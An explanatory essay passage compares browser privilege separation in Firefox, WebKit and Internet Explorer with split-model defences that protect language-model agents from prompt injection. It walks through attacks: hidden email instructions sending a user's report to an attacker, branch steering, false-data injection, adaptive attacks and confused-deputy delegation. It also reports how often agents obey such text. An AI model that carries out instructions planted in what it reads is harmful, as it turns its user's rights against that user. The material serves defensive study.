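Callahan (2017) reports in *Firefox 54* that even version 54 at first limited the extra renderers to users without add-ons, and kept a fifth of those users on a single renderer as a control group.

On Windows, Firefox had separate processes before it had a sandbox, and during that time an attacker who took over a renderer still had the user's own rights. Mozilla's *Update on Multi-Process Firefox* says that the first Windows sandbox arrived with version 50 and was "not yet hardened". The first benefit to users was a browser that froze less often. Mozilla claimed a 400 percent increase in responsiveness, and 700 percent while pages were loading, but did not say how it measured either.

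Much of the burden fell on add-on developers. Some add-ons could not be rewritten for the new system, and many developers did not try. One developer, commenting on Mozilla's *The “Why” of Electrolysis* (2016), called the project "the next round of Firefox ecosystem destruction". In an account quoted in *Why Did Mozilla Remove XUL Add-ons?* (Tsai, 2020), David Teller, who worked on Firefox, argued that the old system was already driving add-on developers away because they had to keep repairing their code as the browser changed. His argument suggests that protecting the add-ons for so long delayed the split but did not save the add-ons.

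### What each process costs in memory

Each renderer needs its own copy of much of the browser's data. Before the release, the Mozilla engineer Eric Rahm, in *Doubling the Number of Content Processes in Firefox*, measured the effect by opening 100 pages in 30 tabs. These are the totals with the tabs open, in mebibytes:

| Renderers | Linux | Windows 7, 64-bit Firefox | macOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (single process) | 457 | 618 | 889 |
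| 1 | 544 | 699 | 1,038 |
| 2 | 586 | 805 | 1,243 |
| 4 | 714 | 1,061 | 1,397 |
| 8 | 871 | 1,334 | 1,694 |

One renderer added 13 to 19 percent to memory use, and eight roughly doubled it, so Mozilla settled on four. In a later test with 30 pages on Windows 10, Firefox with four renderers used 839 MB and Chrome used 1,382 MB. Sharing renderers probably explains much of that gap. An earlier bug report by vladan, *[e10s] Process-per-tab Firefox uses more private bytes than Chrome or IE*, found that Firefox lost its advantage when it gave every tab its own process.

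### Fission

Mozilla began Fission, its version of site isolation, in April 2018, according to The Hacker News (2021). Like Chrome, Firefox needed a lasting defence against Spectre, but it still ran different websites in the same few renderers. Alice's bank and `attacker.com` could share a renderer if she had them open in two tabs, and normally did if one page showed the other in a frame.

Fission gives each site its own renderer, even when the site is embedded in a frame. Mozilla's *Introducing Firefox’s new Site Isolation Security Architecture* (2021) explains that Firefox treats the `http` and `https` versions of a site as different sites. Firefox also uses a public list of domains, such as `github.io`, under which unrelated people publish pages, so `a.github.io` and `b.github.io` run in separate processes.

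Memory was again a constraint. The engineers expected an average session to need at least 100 renderers, and wanted the memory they used before loading a page to total less than 1 GB, or less than 10 MB each. In 2018 each renderer used 17 to 21 MB on Windows and 25 to 35 MB on Linux and macOS. No single change could save enough, so the team looked for hundreds of small ones, since removing 50 KB from each of 100 renderers saves 5 MB.

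These savings let Mozilla double the default from four renderers to eight by version 66. Comparing test versions 59 and 66 on 64-bit Windows, Rahm found almost no change in memory use for most users and a 9 percent increase at the 95th percentile. Memory use rose 6 percent in a stress test. These figures are for eight shared renderers, so they do not show how much extra memory full site isolation needs.

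The first milestone, running a frame in a different process from its page, was due in February 2019, and Mozilla's *Project Fission* scheduled internal use and early testing for 2020. A fraction of ordinary users had Fission by the end of September 2021. Mozilla's *These Weeks in Firefox Issue 101* (2021) reported that data from their browsers had so far shown no problem with stability or performance. A wider rollout began on 9 November, according to Mozilla's *[Experiment] Staged Rollout*, and a later edition of Mozilla's *Project Fission* lists Firefox 95 as the release that brought it to desktop computers. Work on Android was not due to start until around 2021.

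### Confining one library with RLBox

Fission keeps sites apart, but a bug in a font library can still give an attacker control of the whole renderer and access to the data of the site it is showing. Running each library in its own process would use even more memory. RLBox, which academic researchers built with Mozilla engineers, instead confines a library inside the renderer's process.

The build tools compile the library's C or C++ code to WebAssembly, a format designed for running untrusted programs in web pages. They then translate the result back to C and compile it as part of Firefox. As a result, the library can read and write only one region of memory set aside for it, and can call only functions that Firefox has made available. A buffer overflow can still corrupt the library's own data, but not the rest of the renderer's memory.

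The renderer also has to distrust the library's answers, since an attacker may control them. RLBox marks every value from the library as "tainted" in the C++ type system. Suppose a font library returns the position of a letter in one of Firefox's own tables:

```
auto result = sandbox.invoke_sandbox_function(find_letter, c);
int i = result.copy_and_verify([&](int v) {
    return (v >= 0 && v < count) ? v : 0;
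});
```

The compiler rejects code that uses `result` directly as a table position. The programmer has to supply a check, in this case that the number lies within the table. RLBox copies the value before the check, so the library cannot change it afterward. It also automatically ensures that pointers stay within the library's region. Because a missing check causes a compilation error, RLBox addresses many of the interface flaws that ConfFuzz found in other programs. However, the compiler cannot verify that the check is right, and a library controlled by an attacker can still return a valid position for the wrong letter.

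Firefox 95 used this method for the spelling checker Hunspell, the Ogg media library, and Graphite, which arranges letters in complex scripts. Version 96 added the XML parser Expat and Woff2, which unpacks web fonts. In tests with image, video and compression libraries, the researchers found modest overheads and only a minor effect on page load times. The method works best for libraries with narrow interfaces, because developers still have to write the checks by hand.

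### How WebKit and Internet Explorer did it

WebKit, the engine inside Safari, is also used in many other applications. In 2010 Apple announced WebKit2, which built the process split into the engine. An application that uses WebKit2 gets a separate renderer process without building its own process management. WebKit2's interface is mostly asynchronous, so applications usually make a request and receive the answer later.

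Existing applications still had to switch to the new programming interface, because the old one let them handle a page's contents directly. But the old one remained available, so developers could switch when they were ready without holding up Safari, which became multi-process in the summer of 2011. A report to WebKit (2011) describes a deadlock caused by the split, in which the user interface and the renderer waited for each other after someone clicked a button in a Flash audio player.

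Protected Mode, in Internet Explorer 7 on Windows Vista, required less splitting. It left most of the browser in one process but ran that process at a low integrity level, so Windows blocked it from changing most of the user's files and settings. Separate broker processes handled tasks that needed more rights, such as saving a download. For older add-ons, Windows redirected some forbidden writes to a harmless location instead of blocking them.

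This made it harder for an attacker to install a program that would survive a restart, but the low level mainly blocked writing, so the attacker could still read Alice's documents and send them elsewhere. Microsoft separated the interface from the pages in Internet Explorer 8, whose first test version appeared in early 2008, about six months before Chrome.

WebKit has been slower to keep sites apart. Safari often uses different renderers for different sites, but in 2025 WebKit's developers were still working on separating a page from frames that belong to other sites, and had not turned this on by default.

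### Starting with several processes

Ladybird, a browser with a newly written engine, has used several processes since well before its first public release. Each tab has its own renderer, and image decoding and network connections run in other processes. Its developers do not have to preserve old add-ons or keep users on a single-process version, the two burdens that most delayed Firefox.

A browser that is split into processes early may still need different boundaries later. Chrome began with separate renderer processes, yet its engineers took five years to build Site Isolation. Mozilla's equivalent, Fission, took about three and a half years from start to wide release. Mozilla had Chrome's example to follow and had already removed the old add-ons, which would have needed another complete rewrite.

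## How have these designs been applied to language-model agents?

A language-model agent that can read and send someone's email resembles a mail server running as root, because one component reads text from strangers and also has every permission the system might need. Since 2023 researchers have proposed splitting such agents into a model that reads untrusted text and a model that acts. In their tests, this stopped almost every attack, but the split agents often failed at tasks that an unsplit agent could complete. How often they fail depends largely on how much information the reading model is allowed to pass to the acting model.

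### Prompt injection

An agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that do jobs such as searching files or sending email. When the model writes a command in an agreed format, ordinary code runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the model gives a final answer.

The model reads everything as one stream of text, including the user's request and the emails and web pages that its tools return. An attacker can therefore use prompt injection, which means putting instructions in a source such as an email so that the model may follow them as if they came from the user. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains that he named the attack after SQL injection, in which text typed into a form becomes part of a database command. He wrote that nobody knew a reliable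 way to make a model follow instructions in one part of its text while ignoring them in another.

Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, point out that agents normally have full access to all their tools, regardless of what they have just read. Sendmail's address parser similarly ran with root privileges it did not need. A processor can block the execution of memory marked as data, but a model has no equivalent protection to keep it from treating text as instructions.

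Suppose Alice tells her agent, "Send the report to the address in Anna's email." Anna's email includes a message forwarded from a stranger, which contains hidden instructions to send the report to `mallory@example.net` and then email Alice's invoices there too. In an ordinary agent, the model that reads this text also controls the sending tool, so both parts of the attack can work. All the split designs aim to prevent the invoice email, but they differ in how they handle the changed address.

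### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed one of the earliest splits. A privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Between them is the controller, which is ordinary software. Alice's request would go through these steps:

1. The controller gives the request to the privileged model.
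2. The privileged model asks for Anna's latest email. The controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1`, and tells the model only that name.
3. The privileged model asks for the address in `$VAR1`. The controller passes the question and the email to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to send the report to `$VAR2`, and the controller fills in the address.

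The attempt to get the invoices fails because only the quarantined model reads it, and that model cannot send anything. Unlike sshd's worker, it cannot make requests and can only answer questions.

But the stranger can still get the report if the quarantined model follows the hidden instructions and returns `mallory@example.net`, because the controller will then send the report there. Researchers at Google DeepMind described this flaw in 2025, using an almost identical task. OpenSMTPD had a similar weakness in which a malicious address reached its privileged process as ordinary data.

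Willison did not test his design and called it "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model would undo the protection. The quarantined model could also write a summary that persuades the user to copy private data to an attacker's website.

### CaMeL: tracking where a value came from

Google DeepMind's answer to the changed address was CaMeL, published in 2025. Its privileged model sees only Alice's request and turns it into a short program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

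```
email = get_latest_email(sender="Anna")
address = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Which address should the report go to?", email)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=get_file("report"))
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. (CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but they are unrelated to Linux capabilities.) Because `address` comes from `email`, it counts as untrusted too. If a policy allows `send_email` only for trusted recipients, the interpreter stops at the last line and prompts Alice to approve the address, unless she has already done so.

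The stranger can't add a second email, because the model wrote the program before anyone opened Anna's message. The stranger's address now triggers a request for approval, but so does any legitimate address that Alice hasn't used before. Willison worries that people who have to approve many actions will start approving all of them. Users, or someone acting for them, also have to write and update the policies.

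Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in office work, messaging, travel and banking, with attacks hidden in the text that the tools return. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on it with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. No attack succeeded, whereas 41.5 percent succeeded against an agent with no defence. But CaMeL completed only 30.9 percent of the tasks, compared with 61.9 percent for the undefended agent. A little of this gap is due to the test setup, which gave the privileged model three attempts instead of the usual ten. *Twin Agent* reports that CaMeL completed about 35 percent of the tasks in its own paper, which allowed ten attempts.

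*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of cooperating agents, instead calls this drawback "comparatively modest" and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. The drawback probably varies a lot between models, because the privileged model has to write a working program for data it cannot see. CaMeL was also significantly slower than simple filters when *ToolFence* (2026) reran it on AgentDojo.

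Tracking each value's origin leaves another gap. Suppose Alice says, "If Anna's email says the report is final, send it to the board; otherwise, send it to Ben." Both addresses come from Alice, so both are tagged as trusted. The stranger can't insert a new address but can still influence who gets the report by making the quarantined model give the wrong answer about whether Anna's email says the report is final.

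*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis, concludes that tags that track data but not decisions based on untrusted data do not protect every plan. CaMeL has a strict mode intended to close this gap by also tagging values that depend on such decisions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example in which CaMeL misses the influence of a branch that the program does not take.

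*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls attacks on these decisions "Branch Steering" and examines them in agents that operate a computer through its screen. The attacker changes what the screen shows so that the agent follows a harmful branch of its approved plan. Policies help less here because a click's effect depends on what is under the pointer, which makes rules harder to write than for a call like `send_email`.

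### Prompt Flow Integrity: asking at the right moment

Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI), built by Kim and colleagues, also hides untrusted text from the privileged model, which receives only placeholders such as `#DATA0`. Unlike CaMeL, PFI does not require a complete plan in advance, so the privileged model chooses each step after the previous one. The quarantined model may have a few harmless tools, such as web search. PFI starts a fresh copy of it for each question, much as OpenSSH starts a new worker for each connection.

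In Alice's task, the privileged model requests an email address from `#DATA0` and receives `#DATA1`. When it tries to send the report to `#DATA1`, PFI detects that an untrusted value would enter an operation that the quarantined model could not perform. PFI shows Alice the actual address and its source, and prompts her to choose whether to continue. It also prompts her before the privileged model treats any untrusted text as instructions, for example if she had written "do what Anna's email says."

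This protection depends on which senders Alice trusts. She can mark a sender as trusted in PFI's policy, and the privileged model then reads that sender's emails directly. If Alice had marked Anna as trusted, the stranger's forwarded instructions would have reached the privileged model too.

Kim and colleagues tested PFI on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, ten of which they changed so that they relied on data an attacker could alter. They used AgentDojo's existing attacks and added 97 that contained false information, such as phishing links, instead of instructions. The last two columns show the share of tasks in which at least one attack succeeded:

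| Model | Completed without PFI | Completed with PFI | Attacked without PFI | Attacked with PFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.4% | 61.9% | 81.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 63.9% | 48.5% | 63.9% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.4% | 64.9% | 39.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.9% | 47.4% | 47.4% | 0% |

The zeros overstate PFI's protection because Kim and colleagues counted an attack as unsuccessful whenever PFI warned the user. A user who approves a warning without reading it gets no protection. PFI gave about 1.5 warnings per task, compared with 4.1 for an agent that asks before every tool call. According to Kim and colleagues, products such as the email program Shortwave and the command-line program Warp already ask before every call.

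The warnings seem to matter. To imitate an earlier design, Kim and colleagues kept the placeholders but removed the warnings and the option of following untrusted instructions. The share of tasks the agent completed without any attack succeeding fell from 61.9 to 40.2 percent. Hiding the text stopped injected instructions but not false data.

The privileged model caused about three quarters of the failures the researchers examined, by misusing placeholders or asking the quarantined model badly formed questions. All four models date from 2024, so newer ones might fail fewer tasks. PFI also took 63 percent longer on AgentDojo and processed 91 percent more text.

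### How much may cross the boundary?

A privileged model that sees only placeholders cannot base its next step on the content of the untrusted text. Willison's original proposal made an exception that lets the model see answers from a fixed list of categories, because the controller can check them. FIDES, which tracks the flow of information much as CaMeL does, can make a similar exception for yes-or-no answers and choices from short lists. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that sends this month's invoices to the accounting department. A separate model reads each file and returns only whether it is relevant.

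*Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) turned this exception into a general rule. The quarantined model may send the privileged model whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. It may not send free text, since only free text can carry an instruction. qmail-lspawn similarly accepts only digits and slashes in a message number.

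For Alice's task, a developer could have the quarantined model choose from a numbered list of her contacts and pass on only the number. The model could not pass on `mallory@example.net`, which is not on the list, although the stranger might still cause the report to go to the wrong contact. This method doesn't work if Anna's email gives a new address, which would have to be passed as a placeholder, with the same risk as in Willison's design.

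Jacob and colleagues built three agents in an ordinary and a split version:

| Agent and model | What may cross | Completed, ordinary | Completed, split | Attacks succeeding, ordinary | Attacks succeeding, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping, GPT-4o | Two scores for each product review | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Meeting scheduling, GPT-4o | Time slots | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
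| Bug fixing, Claude Sonnet 4 | A file's number and line numbers | 49.7% | 14.6% | 94.3% | 0% |

The shopping and scheduling agents lost no ability, because a few numbers or time slots were enough to make the next decision. The bug-fixing agent lost most of its ability, because its privileged model was told which lines were faulty but not what was wrong with them. The rule also doesn't protect against false information. The shopping agent takes the median of the review scores, so it relies on most reviews being free of attacks.

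Hu and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the type restrictions, later designed Twin Agent, which allows a little free text. One model reads everything and may send the acting model a hint of up to 100 or 200 characters before each step. They reason that attacks on recent models usually need long, persuasive passages, while a useful hint can be short. A separate check blocks hints that look like attacks.

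In a test on 232 bug reports with GPT-5.2, the undefended agent fixed 61.2 percent of the bugs but obeyed 97 percent of the attacks. A strict split, which let nothing cross, fixed no bugs. Twin Agent fixed 62.5 percent, and none of the standard attacks succeeded against it.

Hu and colleagues then attacked their own design. They used a language model to refine malicious hints over 100 rounds, and added text to the bug reports instructing the reading model to copy a hint word for word. It did so every time. When tested on whole tasks, the acting model carried out the attack in 11 of 232 cases, or 4.7 percent. When they repeated those 11 cases five times each, the attack never worked again, so they attribute the successes to chance. That is not very reassuring, since an attacker who can file many bug reports can keep trying. A hundred characters is also enough for an email address, so a hint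 could still lead the acting model to send Alice's report to the stranger.

### Is it the split or the format?

Many designs that split an agent into parts also restrict the format of the data passed between them, so it is hard to tell which change stops the attacks. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested the two changes separately in OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. They took 22,899 malicious emails from LLMail-Inject, an earlier Microsoft contest, and tried them on a single agent running gpt-5-mini that was meant to summarise emails. The attacks tried to make the agent send an email, and 649 of them succeeded.

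Cheng and Tsao then ran those 649 attacks against three other versions. In the split versions, a reader summarises the emails but cannot send any, and an actor can send email but sees only the summary. In the structured versions, the summary is JSON with fixed fields, such as sender, subject and action items.

| Version | Successful attacks | Share of 649 |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 649 | 100% |
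| Single agent with structured summaries | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents with free-text summaries | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents with structured summaries | 0 | 0% |

Splitting the agent reduced successful attacks more than structuring its output did. Splitting cut them from 649 to 2 with free text, and from 92 to 0 with structured summaries. Structure alone cut them from 649 to 92, but after the split only two attacks remained for it to stop, which is too few to show a reliable benefit.

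The sizes of these effects are less certain. The single agent scores 100 percent because Cheng and Tsao selected the attacks that had succeeded against it. Language models can respond differently to the same input, so some of those attacks would probably have failed on a second try even without a defence. Cheng and Tsao don't report repeating the attacks on the single agent to find out how many.

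No one designed these attacks to get past two models. With both defences, 63.7 percent of the injected content still leaked into the reader's summaries, but the actor did not act on it. When Hu and colleagues designed an attack to make Twin Agent's reading model copy malicious hints, the model copied them every time. Cheng and Tsao did not try a similar attack.

The study doesn't report how many legitimate tasks the split agents completed. Summarising email is also easier to protect than Alice's task because it never requires sending anything. Cheng and Tsao also wrote a checker that flags any summary containing an email address. They only recorded the flagged summaries, but recommend blocking them or cleaning them up in real use. In Alice's task, that would remove the address, which is the one piece of information the actor needs.

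### Taking tools away

The software around a single model can also drop privileges by withdrawing the model's dangerous tools before it reads anything untrusted. Under a strict version of this in Willison's 2023 article, a model exposed to untrusted text should have no tools that an attacker could abuse, and if it also handles private data, it should not produce links or images that point to outside sites. Merely displaying an image can send data to an attacker, because the data can be part of the image's web address.

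Meta proposed a more flexible version in October 2025, the "Agents Rule of Two", modelled partly on Chromium's rule for risky code. Within one session, an agent that works without supervision should have no more than two of these:

- input from untrustworthy sources
- access to private data or sensitive systems
- the ability to change things or communicate with the outside

An agent that researches a topic on the web can easily follow this rule because it needs no private data. Alice's task needs all three because the agent must read Anna's untrusted email, open a private report and send it outside. The software could withdraw the sending tool as soon as the agent opens the email, but then Alice would have to send the report herself or approve the message. The software could safely restore the tool in a new session, but only if nothing from the email carried over, and the agent needs the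 address in that email to send the report. Similarly, a web server that drops root gives up a privilege it later needs to check passwords.

Another approach is to choose the agent's tools based on the user's request, before the agent reads anything else. If Alice only asks for a summary, the agent doesn't get the sending tool. Jacob and colleagues note that this limits the damage but does not remove the risk. The approach helps little here, because Alice's request calls for the same tool that the stranger wants to use.

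### Attackers who adapt

Most of the results above come from fixed attacks, but an attacker would change an attack after seeing it fail. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences on five models with attacks that adapt. A language model rewrites each injected text over six rounds, based only on how often the previous versions succeeded.

Filters that look for suspicious text did badly. PIGuard, for example, stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o mini, but 28 percent of the adapted ones succeeded. DRIFT restricts the agent's actions but also uses a language model to spot conflicting instructions, and attacks against it succeeded 2.6 percent of the time when fixed and 6.4 percent when adapted. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall. It tags text by its source, so rewording an attack does not get it past the tags as long as the policy is correct. But CaMeL also caused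 the largest loss of completed tasks on four of the five models.

A low attack success rate may be due to the model rather than the defence. With no defence, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3 percent of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, so any defence tested on that model would look excellent.

Ma and colleagues also found that the risk depends on how much the user leaves open. They compared tasks that specify everything, tasks that leave a detail such as a recipient to outside text, and tasks that leave the action itself open, such as "do everything on my to-do list". On an undefended GPT-4o mini, fixed attacks succeeded 87.5 percent of the time when the action was open, compared with 63.9 and 43.3 percent for the other two kinds.

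Alice's request specifies everything except the recipient's address. A strict defence called ROPE accepts a sensitive value only if it can trace the value back to the user, so it would have to refuse the address or make an exception for Anna's emails. The stranger could exploit that exception.

These experiments used simulated tools or collected attack emails, and none tested a split agent in everyday use. Cheng and Tsao used a real agent platform, but tested it with emails from a contest. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* applies its designs to ten kinds of application, but Jacob and colleagues note that it contains no measurements.

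## Where does the comparison with language-model agents fail?

A language-model agent differs from a login server such as OpenSSH in five ways that affect its security. Designers can reduce much of the difference by building the software around the model more carefully. Two problems are harder to remove. An agent may have to choose its next step based on text a stranger wrote, and ordinary code usually can't check whether a model's answer is true.

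### No barrier inside the model

The kernel keeps one process out of another's memory, no matter what code either of them runs. A language model has no such barrier within its context, the text it reads at one time. Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a model only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. It handles instructions and data in the same way.

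Programmers can completely prevent SQL injection by sending the database a command with gaps and supplying the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a fix like this. Developers can train models to prefer their users' instructions, or mark which passages are untrusted, but he sees these methods as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that lacks one.

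Designers can instead put the barrier between models. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, believe careful design may keep an agent secure even if its model is vulnerable. In the split agent that Cheng and Tsao tested, for example, the reading model can't send email because the platform never gives it the tool. The platform enforces this limit much as a kernel would.

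The comparison with Unix then works fairly well. Within a single process, the kernel can't distinguish an attacker's instructions from the programmer's either, so OpenSSH's designers assumed that an attacker might control the whole worker. *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, from the security company NCC Group, recommends that developers make the same assumption about models and treat any model that reads an attacker's text as the attacker's agent.

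A barrier between models is easier to get past than one between processes. When one process sends text to another, the text is only data unless the receiving program interprets it as a command. A model may follow instructions in any text it reads. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes tests of a system in which a coordinating agent gives work to specialised agents, each with its own CaMeL protection. In every successful attack, untrusted text ended up in the instructions that one agent wrote for another. In one, the coordinator copied text from a website into its instructions for the agent that used Slack, a workplace messaging service. That agent's privileged model then included the attacker's action in its plan.

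The researchers fixed this by sending untrusted data through a separate channel, so that the receiving agent's privileged model never treated it as an instruction. They saw no successful attacks after that.

### When the next step depends on a stranger's text

sshd's monitor can refuse unexpected requests because its programmers knew every step of a login in advance. An agent gets its task from the user, and the later steps may depend on what it finds along the way.

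An agent can make a fixed plan without knowing every detail. If Alice asks her agent to pay the bill in a file, it can plan to read the file and then send the money before it knows the amount or the account. But if she asks it to do the tasks on her to-do list, it can't plan them until it has read the list. Ma and colleagues say that people typically leave some details to the agent, but don't measure how often.

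The usual test, AgentDojo, makes fixed plans look better than they are. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan partway through. The paper adds 60 tasks that all require such a change. Each also contains at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a notice at an online checkout asking the customer to log in first.

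CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, while an undefended agent using GPT-4o completed 53 percent. No attack on CaMeL succeeded, but that protection is of little use if the agent can't complete the tasks. Li and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that a fixed plan can't handle, so the result doesn't measure how often ordinary users would run into this limit. DRIFT, a defence by some of the same researchers that can revise its plan, completed 30 percent with GPT-4o. It reduced the rate of successful attacks from 37.8 to 0.8 percent.

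A plan written in advance can also have branches. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, the privileged model plans for things that might appear on the screen, such as a cookie notice. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks, and roughly half of the steps went unused on any given run. The split agents kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks. This works because screens are fairly predictable. It wouldn't help with Alice's to-do list, because the model can't write a branch for an unknown errand.

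Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, argue that agents often have to replan. A missing piece of software can break a fixed plan without any attacker, and a programmer looking for a bug can't list in advance every file they will need. Replanning gives untrusted data some influence over the plan, so Xiang and colleagues propose having a model check each change using only short, structured descriptions of it rather than the raw text. They don't report testing this.

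If an agent's right next step depends on what a stranger wrote, no design can remove the stranger's influence over that step, because an agent that ignored the text couldn't do the task. sshd doesn't have this problem before login. The closest equivalent comes after login, when Alice can type any command into her shell. If she tells an agent to do everything on a list, she gives something like that shell to anyone who can write on the list.

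### The plan is intact, but the answer is false

sshd's monitor can check a password because it has a stored hash to compare it with. A controller usually has nothing similar for a summary, or for an address that a model found in an email.

Suppose Alice asks her agent to pay her plumber's latest invoice. The privileged model sees only this request and writes a plan:

1. Find recent emails about plumbing.
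2. Ask the quarantined model for the amount and account number on the plumber's invoice.
3. Pay that amount into that account.

A stranger has also sent Alice an email about plumbing, and the quarantined model mistakes part of it for a message from the plumber. It returns an amount of 180 dollars and the stranger's account number. The controller checks that the amount is a number and that the account number has enough digits, and both pass. The agent then carries out every step in the planned order and sends the money to the stranger.

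Limiting the quarantined model's output to numbers doesn't stop an attacker from making it return a false account number. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) acknowledges the same weakness in its design. An attacker might change the answer to "Is this issue marked as critical?" from no to yes, or get the agent to choose the wrong item from a list.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, measured how well existing defences handle such attacks. In their attacks, a stranger's text passes for trusted information, such as the name of an email's sender. They added 108 of these attacks to AgentDojo and tried them on agents using GPT-5.2:

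| Defence | Successful data attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| IsolateGPT, which plans first and then carries out the plan | 40.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% |
| Progent, which limits tool calls by policy | 22.2% |
| CaMeL in strict mode | 0% |

By contrast, AgentDojo's 935 existing attacks, which try to give the model new instructions, succeeded 0.2 percent of the time against the undefended agent. GPT-5.2 had evidently become good at ignoring those fixed instructions, but that did little to protect it from false data.

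CaMeL's strict mode stopped every data attack, but it completed only 36.5 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5 percent for the undefended agent. In its normal mode, 23.1 percent of the attacks succeeded. Choi and colleagues traced this to a programming error that removed the "untrusted" tag from values the quarantined model had extracted, so the figure is weak evidence about the design.

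These tags are probably the best available defense against false data. They record that an account number came from an email, though they can't show whether it is correct. *The LLMbda Calculus* gives a formal guarantee that, in its own system of tags, changing untrusted data cannot affect any value that counts as trusted. A policy can therefore use the tags to stop the payment until someone has checked the number. If Alice has paid the plumber before, ordinary code can compare the number with her records, much as sshd compares hashes. Otherwise, she has to check it herself.

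Asking for approval works only if Alice sees more than the agent's account of what it is doing. Choi and colleagues attacked three commercial coding agents that ask before running a command. The agents did ask, but their explanations relied on the same false data, so a user would probably have approved. Alice would do better to look at the original email or phone the plumber.

A longer piece of writing is even harder to check. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that sends today's schedule to the user's boss. The agent's plan fixes the recipient, but a malicious calendar entry can still change the content of the email. Code can't compare the text with a correct version, because the user wouldn't need the agent to write the email if a correct version already existed.

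Netscape's DNS helper could return false answers even when confined, so this problem is not unique to language models. Chrome's engineers limited the harm from a compromised renderer by keeping each site's data separate, but an agent's task may require it to combine information from several sources.

### An agent already has the rights an attacker wants

An attacker who takes over sshd's worker still has to find a way to become root. Alice's agent can already read her email and spend her money, so an attacker who misleads it needs no further rights.

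This is a form of the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from a 1988 paper by N. Hardy, which *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) cites. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) describes the classic case. A compiler had permission to write statistics into a protected directory, which also held a billing file. A user asked it to save debugging output and gave the billing file's name as the destination. The compiler did what the user asked and overwrote the file, which the user had no right to change. The user did not have to take over the compiler to do this.

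Sendmail had the same problem with `.forward` files, and qmail avoided it by reading them under the recipient's user ID. This works only if the program knows whose request it is handling. But a stranger's request reaches an agent inside text it is reading for Alice, and the agent carries it out with her rights. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the agent in such cases as authorized but used in a way that was not intended.

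*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for an agent with rights that its user lacks. Its example is an agent that shows everyone's salaries to an employee who isn't allowed to see them. qmail's solution works there because the agent can act with the employee's permissions. That solution doesn't protect Alice, because the stranger wants to use her permissions.

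The problem can spread when agents pass work to each other. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a request for payment. The agent forwards this request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user only allowed the first agent to read. The finance agent has valid credentials, so the payment goes through. The payment service can confirm which agent is calling, but it can't detect that a stranger's text led to the call.

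*DelegateGuard* (2026) attributes such failures to giving a subtask more authority than it needs and leaving that authority in place too long. Its design turns the user's request into a grant that lists the purpose, the permitted operations and destinations, and how far agents may pass the grant on. An agent that passes on the grant can narrow it but not widen it. In the invoice example, the finance agent would have received read-only permission, so the payment would have failed. This is an ordinary use of least privilege. Browsers also run with all of their user's rights, and Chrome's engineers found ways to give renderers far fewer.

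Cases are harder when the user's task needs the same right as the attack. David C recommends a simple rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing text from someone should drop to that person's privileges. NCC Group similarly advises limiting a model to what its least trusted source may do. Like withdrawing the sending tool, either rule would stop Alice's agent from sending her report to the address in Anna's email. A grant like DelegateGuard's could let the agent send the report, but Alice couldn't name the recipient in the grant because she doesn't know the address yet.

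David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but can only reduce the risk and damage when the deputy is a model.

### The privileged part is also a model

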